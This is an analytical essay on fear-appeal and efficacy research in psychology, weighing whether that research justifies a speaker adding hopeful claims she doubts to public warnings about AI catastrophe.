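# Fear appeal and efficacy research as a justification for hopeful framing of catastrophic risk

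## What is the argument for adding hope to warnings about AI catastrophe?

A fear appeal is a persuasive message that describes a danger and recommends a response to it. Examples include warnings on cigarette packets, films about drink-driving and leaflets about vaccination. Psychologists have studied since the 1950s which fear appeals change behaviour. People outside the field usually sum up the results as a rule that a frightening message persuades people only if it also tells them they can do something effective. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to Kim Witte's 1992 theory of how people respond to fear appeals, applies this rule to health messages, warning that fear appeals that "don't explain how to reduce a risk can backfire".

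Some people apply the rule to warnings about AI catastrophe, in which AI kills humanity or permanently takes control away from it, and conclude that these warnings should come with hope. This is contentious mainly when the speaker doesn't believe the hopeful part.

Suppose a researcher preparing a public talk puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60%. She expects that even a very large campaign of letters, votes and protests would lower it only to about 55%. A colleague finds her draft accurate but bleak. He says the audience will go home feeling helpless and do nothing, and he advises her to end with "We can fix this if you act."

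Talks like hers change people's minds about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who answered afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But a speaker can describe the danger well without telling the audience what to do next or what that will achieve.

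The colleague's advice also resembles what people working on AI already write. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Within days Tang (2026) had passed on both warnings in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*. That title is an example of hopeful framing, which presents a risk with emphasis on the prospect of averting it.

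Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, went further in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He told readers that each of them has a modest effect but that the public together could have an enormous one, probably larger than that of the AI companies. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligent AI, he argued, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in very large buildings at known locations, so a government that made the matter its top priority could stop the race. His post is full of efficacy statements, which tell an audience that an action works or that they can carry it out, and he argues for them sincerely. If the researcher closed her talk with the same statements, she would be making an unsupported efficacy claim, because she does not think the evidence supports them.

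Others share her doubts. The documentary *The AI Doc* follows its director, Daniel Roher, who becomes frightened about AI, looks for a way to be optimistic, and ends by urging viewers to call their members of Congress and seek an international treaty. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that this would achieve little, because the national security establishment will go on making the final decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replied in *Movie Review*, "not with that attitude". His point seemed to be that public action is less likely to work if people believe Cowen.

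### The terms

*Fear Appeals*, a textbook chapter by Worthington, describes a poster that warns about falls on icy pavements and recommends ice cleats. A student in Florida and a student in Alaska may agree that such a fall is serious, while only the one in Alaska expects to fall. Either may believe that cleats prevent falls but still think they are too expensive. The table lists these distinctions alongside their AI counterparts.

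| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear appeal | A persuasive message that describes a danger and recommends a response to it | A poster about falls on ice that tells students to wear cleats | A talk on AI catastrophe that asks listeners to write to their representatives |
| Threat | The danger as a message presents it or a person perceives it; severity and susceptibility together | The fall, as the poster describes it or a student imagines it | Loss of control over AI, as the speaker describes it or a listener imagines it |
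| Severity | How bad the danger is | A broken hip | The death of everyone |
| Susceptibility | How likely the danger is to affect me | High in Alaska, close to nil in Florida | A listener's estimate that the catastrophe will come in her lifetime |
| Response efficacy | The degree to which the recommended action would reduce the danger | How many falls cleats prevent | How far letters to representatives would lower the risk |
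| Self-efficacy | A person's belief that they can carry out the recommended action | "I can afford cleats and put them on" | "I can write that letter" |
| Collective efficacy | A group's belief that it can achieve a result by acting together | Neighbours who believe that together they can reduce crime | Voters who believe that together they can force a treaty |

The psychologist Albert Bandura coined the term "collective efficacy". ASCD's *The Power of Collective Efficacy* quotes his definition, "a group's shared belief in its conjoint capability" to carry out what a goal requires, and reports that neighbourhoods whose residents share such a belief about crime have significantly less violence. The concept matters here because the sentence "We can fix this if you act" makes a claim about a group ("we") depend on what one listener ("you") does. A listener may be sure that she can write a letter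 but doubt that it would make any difference.

Perceived efficacy, or what people believe an action will achieve, can differ from actual efficacy, or what it will achieve. A sentence on a poster can raise a student's confidence in ice cleats without improving the cleats' grip. In politics the two are harder to separate, because a campaign will be small if its members all think it hopeless. *Defeatism as disempowerment*, a post from mid-2026, argues that defeatist language about AI produces a sense of futility, that futility weakens public pressure, and that weaker pressure means less oversight. On that account, a pessimistic forecast helps to make itself true. The colleague could use this point against the researcher, but it would answer only part of her doubt. Her figure of 55% already assumes that a great many people act, and she doubts how much their action would change.

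Researchers usually report the effect of a message as an effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Two invented examples illustrate the scale of *d*. In the first, two groups of drivers rate how firmly they intend to wear a seat belt on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw a film with advice in it average 5.0, and those who saw the film without the advice average 4.4. If the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.4. In the second, readers of an AI warning rate their support for regulation. Those whose version includes an efficacy statement average 4.9 and the others average 4.6, so with the same standard deviation *d* is 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random reader who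 saw the efficacy statement scores higher than a random reader who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the statement had no effect.

### Three meanings of "hope"

Advice to add hope is hard to assess until one knows which meaning of "hope" is intended. It can mean an emotion that a message stirs in its audience, a belief that a particular action works (which the efficacy terms above describe), or an expectation that things will turn out well. Academic writers combine these in different ways. For example, Mortreux, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Hope as an enabler of climate change adaptation*, treat hope as both an emotion and a cognitive process of identifying goals and pathways to reach them.

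Philosophers have drawn the most careful distinction between hoping for an outcome and forecasting it. A patient, for example, can hope for a miraculous cure she does not expect. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), to hope for an outcome is to desire it and believe it possible, though many philosophers think hope requires something more, such as a distinctive emotional engagement with the outcome. Optimism adds the belief that the outcome is more likely than not, or more likely than other people judge it to be from the evidence.

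By that standard, the researcher can honestly say she hopes humanity will avoid catastrophe, since she gives it a 40% chance, but she can't honestly predict that it will. She thinks action would be moderately effective, with a vast effort raising that chance by five percentage points. Listeners could take "We can fix this if you act" as encouragement, a claim about what their action would achieve, or a prediction of success.

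A forecast can also be grim when belief in efficacy is strong, or hopeful when it is weak. A drug that raises a patient's chance of survival from 5% to 15% works, but the forecast is still grim. Someone who is certain that AI will turn out well whatever anyone does has a hopeful forecast and no reason to act on it. Surveys do not always measure the two separately. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes research on climate change that distinguished "constructive hope" from "false hope". Agreeing that "humanity will rise to the occasion" counted as constructive hope, and agreeing that nature will take care of the problem counted as false hope. Both statements are forecasts. They differ in who or what is expected to solve the problem, but neither expresses a belief that a particular action helps.

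### The argument in five premises

The colleague gave his advice in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the reasoning that would justify it runs as follows.

1. Warnings that give people no reason to believe in an effective response fail to move them, or backfire.
2. Adding efficacy statements to such warnings repairs the fault.
3. The finding holds for warnings about AI catastrophe.
4. No truthful statement open to the speaker would do as well as the claim she doubts.
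5. The gain from making the claim outweighs the wrong of saying what one doubts, together with whatever it costs.

Therefore the speaker may make the unsupported efficacy claim.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about how audiences behave. Their usual source is *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), which pooled earlier experiments and linked the greatest behaviour change to strong fear combined with high efficacy. Writers on existential risk have turned this idea into practical advice. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for organisations in that field, warns that emotional appeals not matched by actionable steps can lead to panic or apathy. Premise 1 covers two outcomes that call for different evidence, since a warning may have no effect or may backfire and make its audience less willing to act. Premise 2 depends on whether people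 believe the added sentence. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 paper, specifies "clear, credible efficacy information", and an audience may find a sentence credible whether or not the speaker does.

Premise 3 is also empirical. It applies results from dangers like falls and infections, where people can protect themselves by taking precautions, to a danger that no one can avert alone. Worthington suggests that a message can raise response efficacy by giving examples of the action preventing the danger in the past, but nobody can point to an AI catastrophe that public pressure has prevented. Experiments can test whether this matters to audiences. Johanna began to do so at Oxford in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by giving Americans fearful, hopeful or mixed articles about AI.

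Premises 1 to 3 alone would show only that a speaker who has something true and encouraging to say about what her audience can do should say it. Premise 4, which is partly empirical, is needed to justify making a claim she doubts. The researcher could say that the odds are bad, that public pressure would improve them somewhat, and how to apply it. An experiment could test whether that ending or "We can fix this if you act" moves more people. No experiment on audiences could establish whether either ending is truthful, since that depends on what the researcher believes and how much an honest speaker may leave unsaid.

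Alternatives could also change more than the last line of the talk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) agree that extinction warnings set off psychological defences, and observe that three years of prominence for these warnings had not brought mass mobilisation. They propose talking instead about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to children. A reader could accept everything they say about the failure of frightening messages without concluding that the colleague's advice is right.

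Premise 5 is a moral claim. Facts bear on it, such as how many people would act, how much their action would lower the risk, and how much trust the speaker would lose if she were found out. But someone still has to decide how much a doubtful assertion matters compared with those things, and whether they can be compared at all. The guide for existential-risk organisations that warns about apathy also says that selective presentation and manipulative framing are unethical. That judgment depends on a moral view, since no finding about apathy implies it.

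Persuasion research could not supply the missing premise even if every experiment supported the colleague. Participants read a text and answer questions, and the experimenter does not vary whether the speaker believes the text. Suppose Wiblin and the researcher deliver the same paragraph to similar audiences with equal conviction in their voices, but only one of them believes it. The two audiences should respond alike, and *d* would be the same for both. Even the ethical advice in the textbooks is mostly about what fear does to the audience. Worthington calls fear inappropriate, or even unethical, where efficacy is low and the message cannot raise it much, because frightened people who see no way out may do things that harm their health. That advice leaves open whether a speaker may raise the audience's confidence by telling them something she doubts.

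Premises 4 and 5 are also linked by the speaker's own estimate of what action would achieve. If the researcher thought public pressure would do nothing to prevent the catastrophe, the action her closing line prompted would, in her view, bring little gain to weigh against the wrong. If she thought it very effective, she could truthfully say so and would not need the claim. The argument is meant for someone between these positions, who thinks action is worth having but that a truthful account of its value would move too few people to act.

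## How is efficacy supposed to turn fear into action?

Psychologists developed the theory behind the colleague's advice over about forty years, starting with a lecture on dental hygiene.

### From tooth decay to danger control

Janis and Feshbach (1953), in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, studied 200 high-school students in Connecticut. Three groups each heard a different version of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental care, and a fourth served as a control. All three versions had the same speaker, facts about tooth decay and advice. The strong version emphasized pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate version described these dangers more factually, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them.

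Students learned the facts equally well from all three versions of the lecture. But a week later, those who had heard the minimal version had followed the advice most, while the strong version had produced no significant change in dental habits. The minimal group was also the most resistant to a later message that contradicted the lecture.

Janis and Feshbach suggested that the strong version left students tense, that the advice did not fully relieve this tension, and that people in this state become motivated to ignore or play down the threat. Psychologists call this defensive avoidance. According to *Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017), typical forms include forgetting the message, losing interest in the topic and denying that the threat matters.

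The colleague's advice traces back to this explanation, which the experiment did not test. Janis and Feshbach varied how frightening the lecture was but kept its advice the same, so they could not tell whether more reassuring advice would have made the most frightening version effective.

Later results conflicted. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* (Stuteville, 1970) reports that researchers replicated the finding several times. But *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau) describes other experiments in which the more frightening message got more compliance, and *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (Leventhal, Singer and Jones, 1965) found that fear strengthened people's intentions to get a tetanus shot.

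In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed the parallel response model, which offered a possible explanation for why fear sometimes went with action and sometimes with avoidance. Suppose a ferry passenger smells smoke. She can look for the lifeboats, or she can put on headphones and tell herself that it is only the kitchen. The first response is danger control, because it deals with the fire, and the second is fear control, because it deals only with how she feels. Leventhal treated these as separate processes, so a frightening message could set off either or both. His model did not predict which process would dominate.

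Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory of 1975 concentrated instead on what people think when they hear a warning. *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (Balla and Hagger, 2024) describes two sets of judgments. A smoker making a threat appraisal considers how bad lung cancer is, how likely she is to get it, and what she enjoys about smoking. In a coping appraisal, she considers whether quitting would reduce the risk and what drawbacks quitting would have. In 1983, Rogers and a colleague added self-efficacy, her belief that she could quit. Together these judgments determine her protection motivation, roughly her intention to protect herself.

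Balla and Hagger report that coping appraisals tend to correlate more strongly with intentions and behaviour than threat appraisals do. That fits the colleague's view that people need to hear about solutions, but correlations are weak support for it because the behaviour may shape the appraisals. Someone who already exercises every day will find it easy to believe that exercise works and that she can do it.

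### Witte's model, step by step

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model (EPPM). She used Rogers's four beliefs (severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy) to predict which of Leventhal's two processes would dominate. She also proposed that people who avoid a message have a separate motive, the wish to defend themselves against fear. Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012), in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, explain that this matters because earlier theories grouped together everyone who ignored the advice, whether the message had left them unmoved or frightened them into denial.

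One example is a 25-minute musical that Roberto helped design for women in rural Bangladesh. It urges women with breast problems to get free cancer screening at a local clinic.

A woman in the audience first judges the threat. If she thinks breast cancer is unlikely to affect her or isn't serious, she doesn't consider whether screening works, and she does nothing. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few households responded because people underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

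If the woman does feel threatened, she then judges efficacy, meaning whether screening would help and whether she can find the time to go. If a message leaves this out, Witte writes, people rely on past experience and what they already believe. A warning without an efficacy statement therefore need not leave its audience feeling powerless, since they may already believe that a response works and that they can carry it out.

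The last step depends on how the two judgments compare. If the woman's sense of efficacy is greater than her sense of threat, danger control dominates and she goes to the clinic. If the threat seems greater, fear control dominates. She may stop thinking about cancer, deny that she is at risk, or decide that the performers are trying to manipulate her. According to Witte, threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines which kind of response they have.

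Witte calls the point where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the critical point. People who are very confident in the remedy never reach it, so frightening them more only makes them more willing to act. People with no confidence reach it as soon as they feel threatened. People with some confidence cope at first, but if the message gets more frightening and their confidence stays the same, the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up.

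Fear control can include protest as well as passive denial. Witte puts nuclear accidents among the hazards for which people feel a high threat and low efficacy, and she classes angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as fear control, along with ignoring the reactor. Her scheme therefore treats protest as a failure, which makes sense if the aim is for residents to follow safety instructions. But someone warning about AI may want her listeners to protest.

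### Subtracting threat from efficacy

Witte also wanted health workers to be able to find out which process was dominating in an audience before they wrote a message. Her Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale has twelve statements, six about efficacy and six about threat, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each total can therefore run from 6 to 30. The Communication Initiative's *Use of Fear Appeals in Public Health Campaigns and in Patient/Provider Encounters*, which reproduces the scale, gives the rule for scoring it:

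critical value = efficacy total − threat total

Subtracting a person's threat score from their efficacy score gives a value that indicates danger control if positive and fear control if negative. For example, a person who scores 15 for efficacy and 19 for threat has a value of −4.

The scale has blanks for the threat and the recommended response, so one can fill in "AI catastrophe" and "writing to my representative". The table gives invented scores for someone in the researcher's audience, first after her bleak draft and then after the same talk plus a rousing promise that letters will prevent the catastrophe.

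| Belief (three statements each) | After the bleak draft | With the promise added |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 15 | 15 |
| Susceptibility | 11 | 11 |
| **Threat total** | **26** | **26** |
| Response efficacy | 4 | 14 |
| Self-efficacy | 8 | 14 |
| **Efficacy total** | **12** | **28** |
| **Critical value** | **−14** | **+2** |

The model predicts that a listener who hears the bleak draft will engage in fear control and try not to think about AI. Adding the promise changes the prediction to danger control, in which she writes the letter. The prediction depends only on her beliefs, so it is the same whether letters would prevent the catastrophe or do nothing.

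An honest speaker who follows the model can be tempted to exaggerate. In the same example, the threat total is 26, so the listener needs an efficacy total of at least 27 for a positive value. Even if the researcher hands out a template letter and a stamped envelope, and so raises self-efficacy to its maximum of 15 without exaggerating, response efficacy must still reach 12 out of 15. That is an average rating of 4 out of 5 for statements such as "Writing to my representative is effective in preventing AI catastrophe." A listener who understood and accepted the researcher's own modest estimate of what a campaign could achieve would have little reason to agree so strongly.

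Experiments in this tradition also treat efficacy as something a message states. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, had 153 student smokers read bogus educational essays that gave different accounts of how effectively quitting reduces the risks of smoking, though the real benefit of quitting was the same for every student. This design can show what happens when people believe a remedy works, whether the message is true or false.

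The theory therefore makes the same predictions for harmful advice. Simpson gives the example of a warning that vaccines cause autism, which tells parents to protect their children by refusing vaccination. A parent who believes the warning sees a serious threat and an easy remedy that seems sure to work. The EPPM predicts that she will refuse vaccination, and this would count as danger control, even though vaccines do not cause autism and refusing them leaves her child exposed to disease. A model of persuasion should predict this, since false warnings do persuade people. But a prediction of danger control is not evidence that the recommended action is worth taking.

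There are also reasons to doubt how much the critical value can predict. When Witte introduced the idea in 1995 she used a slightly different formula, first converting each person's scores into *z*-scores, which measure how far someone is from the average of the sample:

discriminating value = *z*(efficacy) − *z*(threat)

Since *z*-scores average zero, these differences do too. If the scores are spread fairly evenly around their averages, the method will classify about half of any audience as controlling their fear, however calm or terrified the audience is. The twelve-statement scale avoids this by using raw totals, but then one point of threat cancels exactly one point of efficacy, and it is unclear why agreeing that a catastrophe would be severe should offset agreeing that a letter is easy to write.

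Witte tested the formula in two pilot studies, in which students read a message about AIDS and condoms. The analysis of the smaller study, which had 40 students, included 20 positive and 19 negative values. In both studies, students with positive values had significantly more favourable attitudes to condoms than the other students, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their intentions to use them. In the larger study, which had 146 students, behaviour did not differ significantly after six weeks either. Contrary to prediction, the students whom the formula placed in danger control were more inclined to dismiss the message as exaggerated or boring. Witte described the statistical support as weak and the results as preliminary.

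Severity would be even harder to measure for AI than it was for her. Nearly all the students called AIDS extremely serious, whichever version of the message they had read, so she asked them to rank it among other ways to die, such as drowning, torture and being buried alive in sand. Listeners asked about the death of everyone on Earth would presumably also rate it near the top of the scale, so their threat totals would differ almost entirely because of how likely they thought it was.

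### What Witte advises when efficacy is low

For an audience with a negative score, Witte recommends talking only about efficacy. She reasons that these people are already too frightened and that more fear will push them further into avoidance. For people with positive scores, she recommends including both threat and efficacy, because the threat keeps them motivated.

Witte's rule differs from the colleague's plan of adding encouragement to an alarming talk. Under this rule, if the researcher's listeners are already terrified and hopeless, she should drop the alarming part and spend the time on what they can do. If they know nothing about the danger, she has to explain it and include efficacy material strong enough to match the fear she creates.

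According to the Communication Initiative, a strong efficacy message by Witte's standards explains how to carry out the action, helps people overcome obstacles, gives evidence that the action works and perhaps includes some practice through role play. Encouragement such as "We can fix this if you act" does none of these things, so it would not be a strong efficacy message on its own.

Witte also says communicators should not persuade people that something is safe when it isn't, or when nobody knows whether it is. They should admit the uncertainty, even though this may make people feel more threatened, and set out specific steps that reduce the danger. Her rule is about claims of safety, but overstating a remedy comes close to breaking it, because people who think writing letters will prevent a catastrophe also think they are safer than they are.

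She cites an opinion poll conducted near two French nuclear power stations to show what frightened people want to know. After the Chernobyl accident, authorities in several European countries had tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Only 11% of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened. Another 43% wanted information about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation.

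Health campaigns have put the advice into practice. When avian flu reached Egypt in 2006, a campaign based on the EPPM urged bird owners to cage their birds and to seek medical care quickly if they fell ill. HC3's *The Extended Parallel Processing Model*, a primer for health campaigners, reports that the proportion of bird owners who felt both highly threatened and highly able to respond rose from 7% to 29% between 2006 and 2008. People who remembered the campaign better were also more likely to cage their birds. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this the campaign caused. But the campaign's efficacy messages had an advantage that the researcher lacks, because caging a bird keeps it away from the family and an owner can do it without help.

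An experiment in Namibia was less encouraging. Ferrara and colleagues report that Muthusamy, Levine and Weber randomly assigned 434 university students to read different messages about HIV and condoms, or none. Most students said HIV terrified them, including those who read nothing. Witte recommends giving such audiences efficacy messages without threat, and one group read only a message of that kind. Its results did not differ substantially from those of the students who read nothing. Across the whole sample, students who felt more confident about condoms used them more, but the messages did little to increase condom use. The experimenters thought a more powerful efficacy message might work, and wondered what it could include "while maintaining factual accuracy".

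### Popova's critique

In 2012 the communication researcher Lucy Popova reviewed the evidence for the twelve propositions in Witte's theory. She found that researchers had never explicitly tested a few of them and that none had unequivocal support. She thought Witte had developed the concepts thoroughly, but researchers measured some of them inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell whether two studies tested the same thing. She also questioned several of the theory's assumptions, including those about how its components combine and how thresholds and time affect the response, and criticized it for neglecting the audience's state before the message arrives.

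Witte has a partial answer to the last of these criticisms. Her 1995 paper and the diagnostic scale are meant to find out how frightened and how confident people already are. The Namibian experiment suggests that this is not enough, since the experimenters could not work out what to say to an audience just from knowing it was terrified.

How the components combine matters more for the colleague's argument. Ferrara and colleagues, including Witte herself, acknowledge that pooled experiments fit the EPPM less well than a simpler additive model, in which threat and efficacy each make a message more persuasive. An additive model has no critical point, so making the researcher's bleak draft more frightening would not turn people away. The draft would still persuade fewer people than a version with efficacy in it.

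Later work by Witte's collaborators supports part of the theory. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed 164 college students about their social distancing at two points during the COVID-19 pandemic. The results agreed with all of the model's hypotheses about danger control, in which people respond to a threat by protecting themselves. However, a survey that tracks people's existing beliefs can't establish what would happen if a message changed them. The claim that warnings backfire comes from the other half of the theory, fear control, which predicts that frightened people who see no remedy will turn away.

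## Do warnings fail when they offer no effective response?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the claim that frightening messages need to offer an effective response. The strong hypothesis is that fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire, leaving people less willing to act than if they had never seen the message. The weak hypothesis is that such appeals work less well than appeals with efficacy statements, and perhaps don't work at all.

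The researcher preparing her talk needs to know which hypothesis is right. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 people in her audience would write to their representative without hearing her. If the strong hypothesis is true, her bleak draft might cut that to 6, and she would do better not to give the talk. If the weak hypothesis is true, the bleak draft might raise it to 14, and a version with an efficacy statement might raise it to 20. Leaving out the statement would then mean fewer letters, but the talk would still be worth giving.

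### Where the popular rule comes from

The usual source for the rule is *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, by Witte and Mike Allen. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. This one linked strong fear combined with low efficacy to "the greatest levels of defensive responses". That finding is about how defensive people became, so it doesn't show that frightening messages without efficacy fail. Someone can be defensive about a message and still be more likely to follow its advice than if she hadn't seen it.

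*Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a shortened French translation, sorts messages into four groups by whether threat and efficacy were high or low. Messages high in both were the most persuasive. But messages with high threat and low efficacy were also more persuasive than either kind of low-threat message, which Allen and Witte had not expected. They found no evidence that fear appeals had negative effects.

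Allen and Witte also found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy. The EPPM predicts an interaction, in which the effect of a more threatening message depends on how much efficacy comes with it. They suggested they might have had too few studies to detect one.

The reported correlations help explain how a message can provoke defensiveness and still persuade. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. Stronger fear appeals were associated with both more defensive responses (0.20) and more of the recommended behaviour (0.15, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.3). People who reacted more defensively tended to comply less (−0.18). A frightening message may therefore make some people defensive while persuading others, and its average effect can still be positive.

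Yet Allen and Witte advised health workers that strong fear appeals are effective only with equally strong efficacy messages, and warned of a boomerang effect without them. Their theory supports that advice, but their results on persuasion don't support the word "only". The stronger claim was still in use in 2026, when *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging*, a paper about long-lasting industrial chemicals that contaminate drinking water, cited the EPPM to say that threat information is not enough by itself and that too much fear can cause a backlash.

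### Do warnings without efficacy statements backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues ran the largest test of the strong hypothesis. They searched for experiments up to February 2015, and 127 articles met their criteria, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a relatively frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none at all. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single effect size for each sample.

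Overall, fear appeals moved people in the intended direction (*d* = 0.29). The effect was larger in the 92 samples where the message included an efficacy statement (*d* = 0.43) than in the 154 where it didn't (*d* = 0.21).

If scores follow a bell curve, these numbers mean that about 67 of 100 people who saw a fear appeal with an efficacy statement would score above the comparison group's midpoint, compared with about 58 of 100 who saw one without. In the comparison group itself, 50 of 100 would.

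The strong hypothesis predicts a figure below 50 for warnings without efficacy statements. The 95% confidence interval for their effect, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.13 to 0.29, entirely above zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the results disconfirm the strong hypothesis and support the weak one. They also tested many other conditions, such as whether the message mentioned death and whether it recommended a single action or a habit, and found none in which fear appeals reliably backfired. *There is something to fear* (2015), the announcement from their university, the University of Illinois, reports that Dolores Albarracín, the senior researcher, saw no evidence of backfiring.

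Making messages more frightening did not turn people away either. In the 21 samples that compared high fear with moderate fear, the average difference was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Past a certain point, extra fear seemed to add nothing. However, these samples compared different people. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite newer research that measures the same person at different levels of fear and finds that persuasion rises with fear and then falls.

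An average above zero also doesn't mean every warning helps. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Some of the messages behind the 0.21 average may have worked very well, and others may have done harm.

One likely reason for the variation is that the category "without an efficacy statement" includes both messages that don't mention efficacy and messages that cast doubt on it. Some experimenters gave one group a message saying that the recommended action works, or is easy, and gave another group a message casting doubt on it. Tannenbaum and colleagues generally put the second kind in this category. For example, Smalec and Klingle tested messages urging people with bulimia to seek help. The encouraging version told them it would be easy, while the discouraging one said it would probably be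 "pretty difficult to admit to some stranger". The more frightening message did far better than the comparison when paired with encouragement (*d* = 1.40), but worse when paired with discouragement (*d* = −0.60). Only 22 people contributed to each figure, so either could be far from the truth.

The same pattern appears in several other experiments on their list. Smerecnik and Ruiter's HIV warning had a *d* of 0.76 when it said condoms prevent infection and −0.19 when it said infection is possible even with a condom. Wong and Cappella's much larger experiment, with about 280 people behind each figure, found 0.81 with high efficacy and −0.01 with low efficacy. An older experiment by Chu found the opposite. The most frightening version beat the moderately frightening one by 1.06 among people given a low-efficacy message, compared with 0.36 among those given a high-efficacy message.

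Together these results suggest that a warning can lose most or all of its effect when it presents the recommended response as ineffective. They are weak evidence that such a warning does harm, because most of the negative effects come from small groups and the largest of these experiments found an effect close to zero.

### What does adding an efficacy statement do?

The researcher's colleague can't be sure that efficacy statements caused the gap between 0.43 and 0.21, because the two figures come mostly from different experiments, with different dangers, remedies and audiences. Experimenters randomly assigned people to see more or less frightening messages, but whether an experiment included an efficacy statement was not random. The comparison between the two sets of experiments is therefore correlational, as Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge.

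In the same meta-analysis, fear appeals that recommended a one-time action, such as a vaccination, had an average *d* of 0.43, and those that recommended a repeated one, such as regular exercise, averaged 0.21. These are the same averages as for appeals with and without efficacy statements. If writers tend to include efficacy statements when they recommend vaccinations and omit them when they recommend exercise, some of the apparent benefit of the statements could come from the ease of doing something only once.

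Tannenbaum and colleagues checked for this kind of overlap by analysing all their variables together, and the results were the same. But that check covers only the features they recorded, so it can't rule out, for instance, that effective remedies are easier to praise convincingly. If so, the messages with efficacy statements would also be the ones with better remedies, and the benefit of those statements might not carry over to a remedy as doubtful as a letter-writing campaign.

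Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping the danger and the remedy the same and randomly assigning people to read different accounts of the remedy. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) is a meta-analysis that included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy in this way, covering all four combinations of high and low threat with high and low efficacy. The experiments also had to measure what people did, not only what they thought or intended. Only six studies qualified.

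In those six studies, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). Allen and Witte had not found this interaction. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

Their finding that threat had no effect under low efficacy fits the weak hypothesis. It also leaves more room for the strong one than it first seems to, as some arithmetic shows. People with high threat and high efficacy scored 0.31 above those with low threat and high efficacy, and 0.71 above those with high threat and low efficacy. The high-threat, low-efficacy group was therefore about 0.40 below the low-threat, high-efficacy group:

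0.71 − 0.31 = 0.40

If efficacy made no difference when the threat was low, the two low-threat groups would have the same score. Raising the threat for people with low efficacy would then have lowered their score by 0.40, which is a backfire. If raising the threat had no effect on them, efficacy must have raised scores by 0.40 even when the threat was low. The pooled averages need not fit together exactly, but the two findings of "no effect" can't both be exactly zero. Six studies are too few to show how the 0.40 divides between the two effects. Tannenbaum and colleagues list this meta-analysis among those that found negative effects.

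Other tests of the interaction have been less favourable to the EPPM. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, an earlier meta-analysis by de Hoog and colleagues found no significant interaction between response efficacy and either severity or susceptibility. In *Examining Mechanisms Underlying Fear-Control in the Extended Parallel Process Model*, Quick, LaVoie and colleagues tested advertisements about hearing loss and an invented virus, and found partial support for the rival additive model.

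Bigsby and Albarracín also collected experiments that varied efficacy directly. They found more of them, with 19 comparisons and 2,166 people, because they accepted intentions as well as behaviour as outcomes. In each comparison, everyone saw a highly frightening message, but the information about efficacy differed between groups. The average *d* was 0.79.

The table compares these results. Its last column shows how many out of 100 people in the first group would score above the midpoint of the second group, so 50 would mean no difference.

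| Meta-analysis | First group compared with second group | *d* | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear appeal without an efficacy statement, compared with a milder message, a neutral one or none | 0.21 | 58 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear appeal with an efficacy statement, compared with a milder message, a neutral one or none | 0.43 | 67 |
| Peters and colleagues | High threat compared with low threat, when efficacy is high | 0.31 | 62 |
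| Peters and colleagues | High efficacy compared with low efficacy, when threat is high | 0.71 | 76 |
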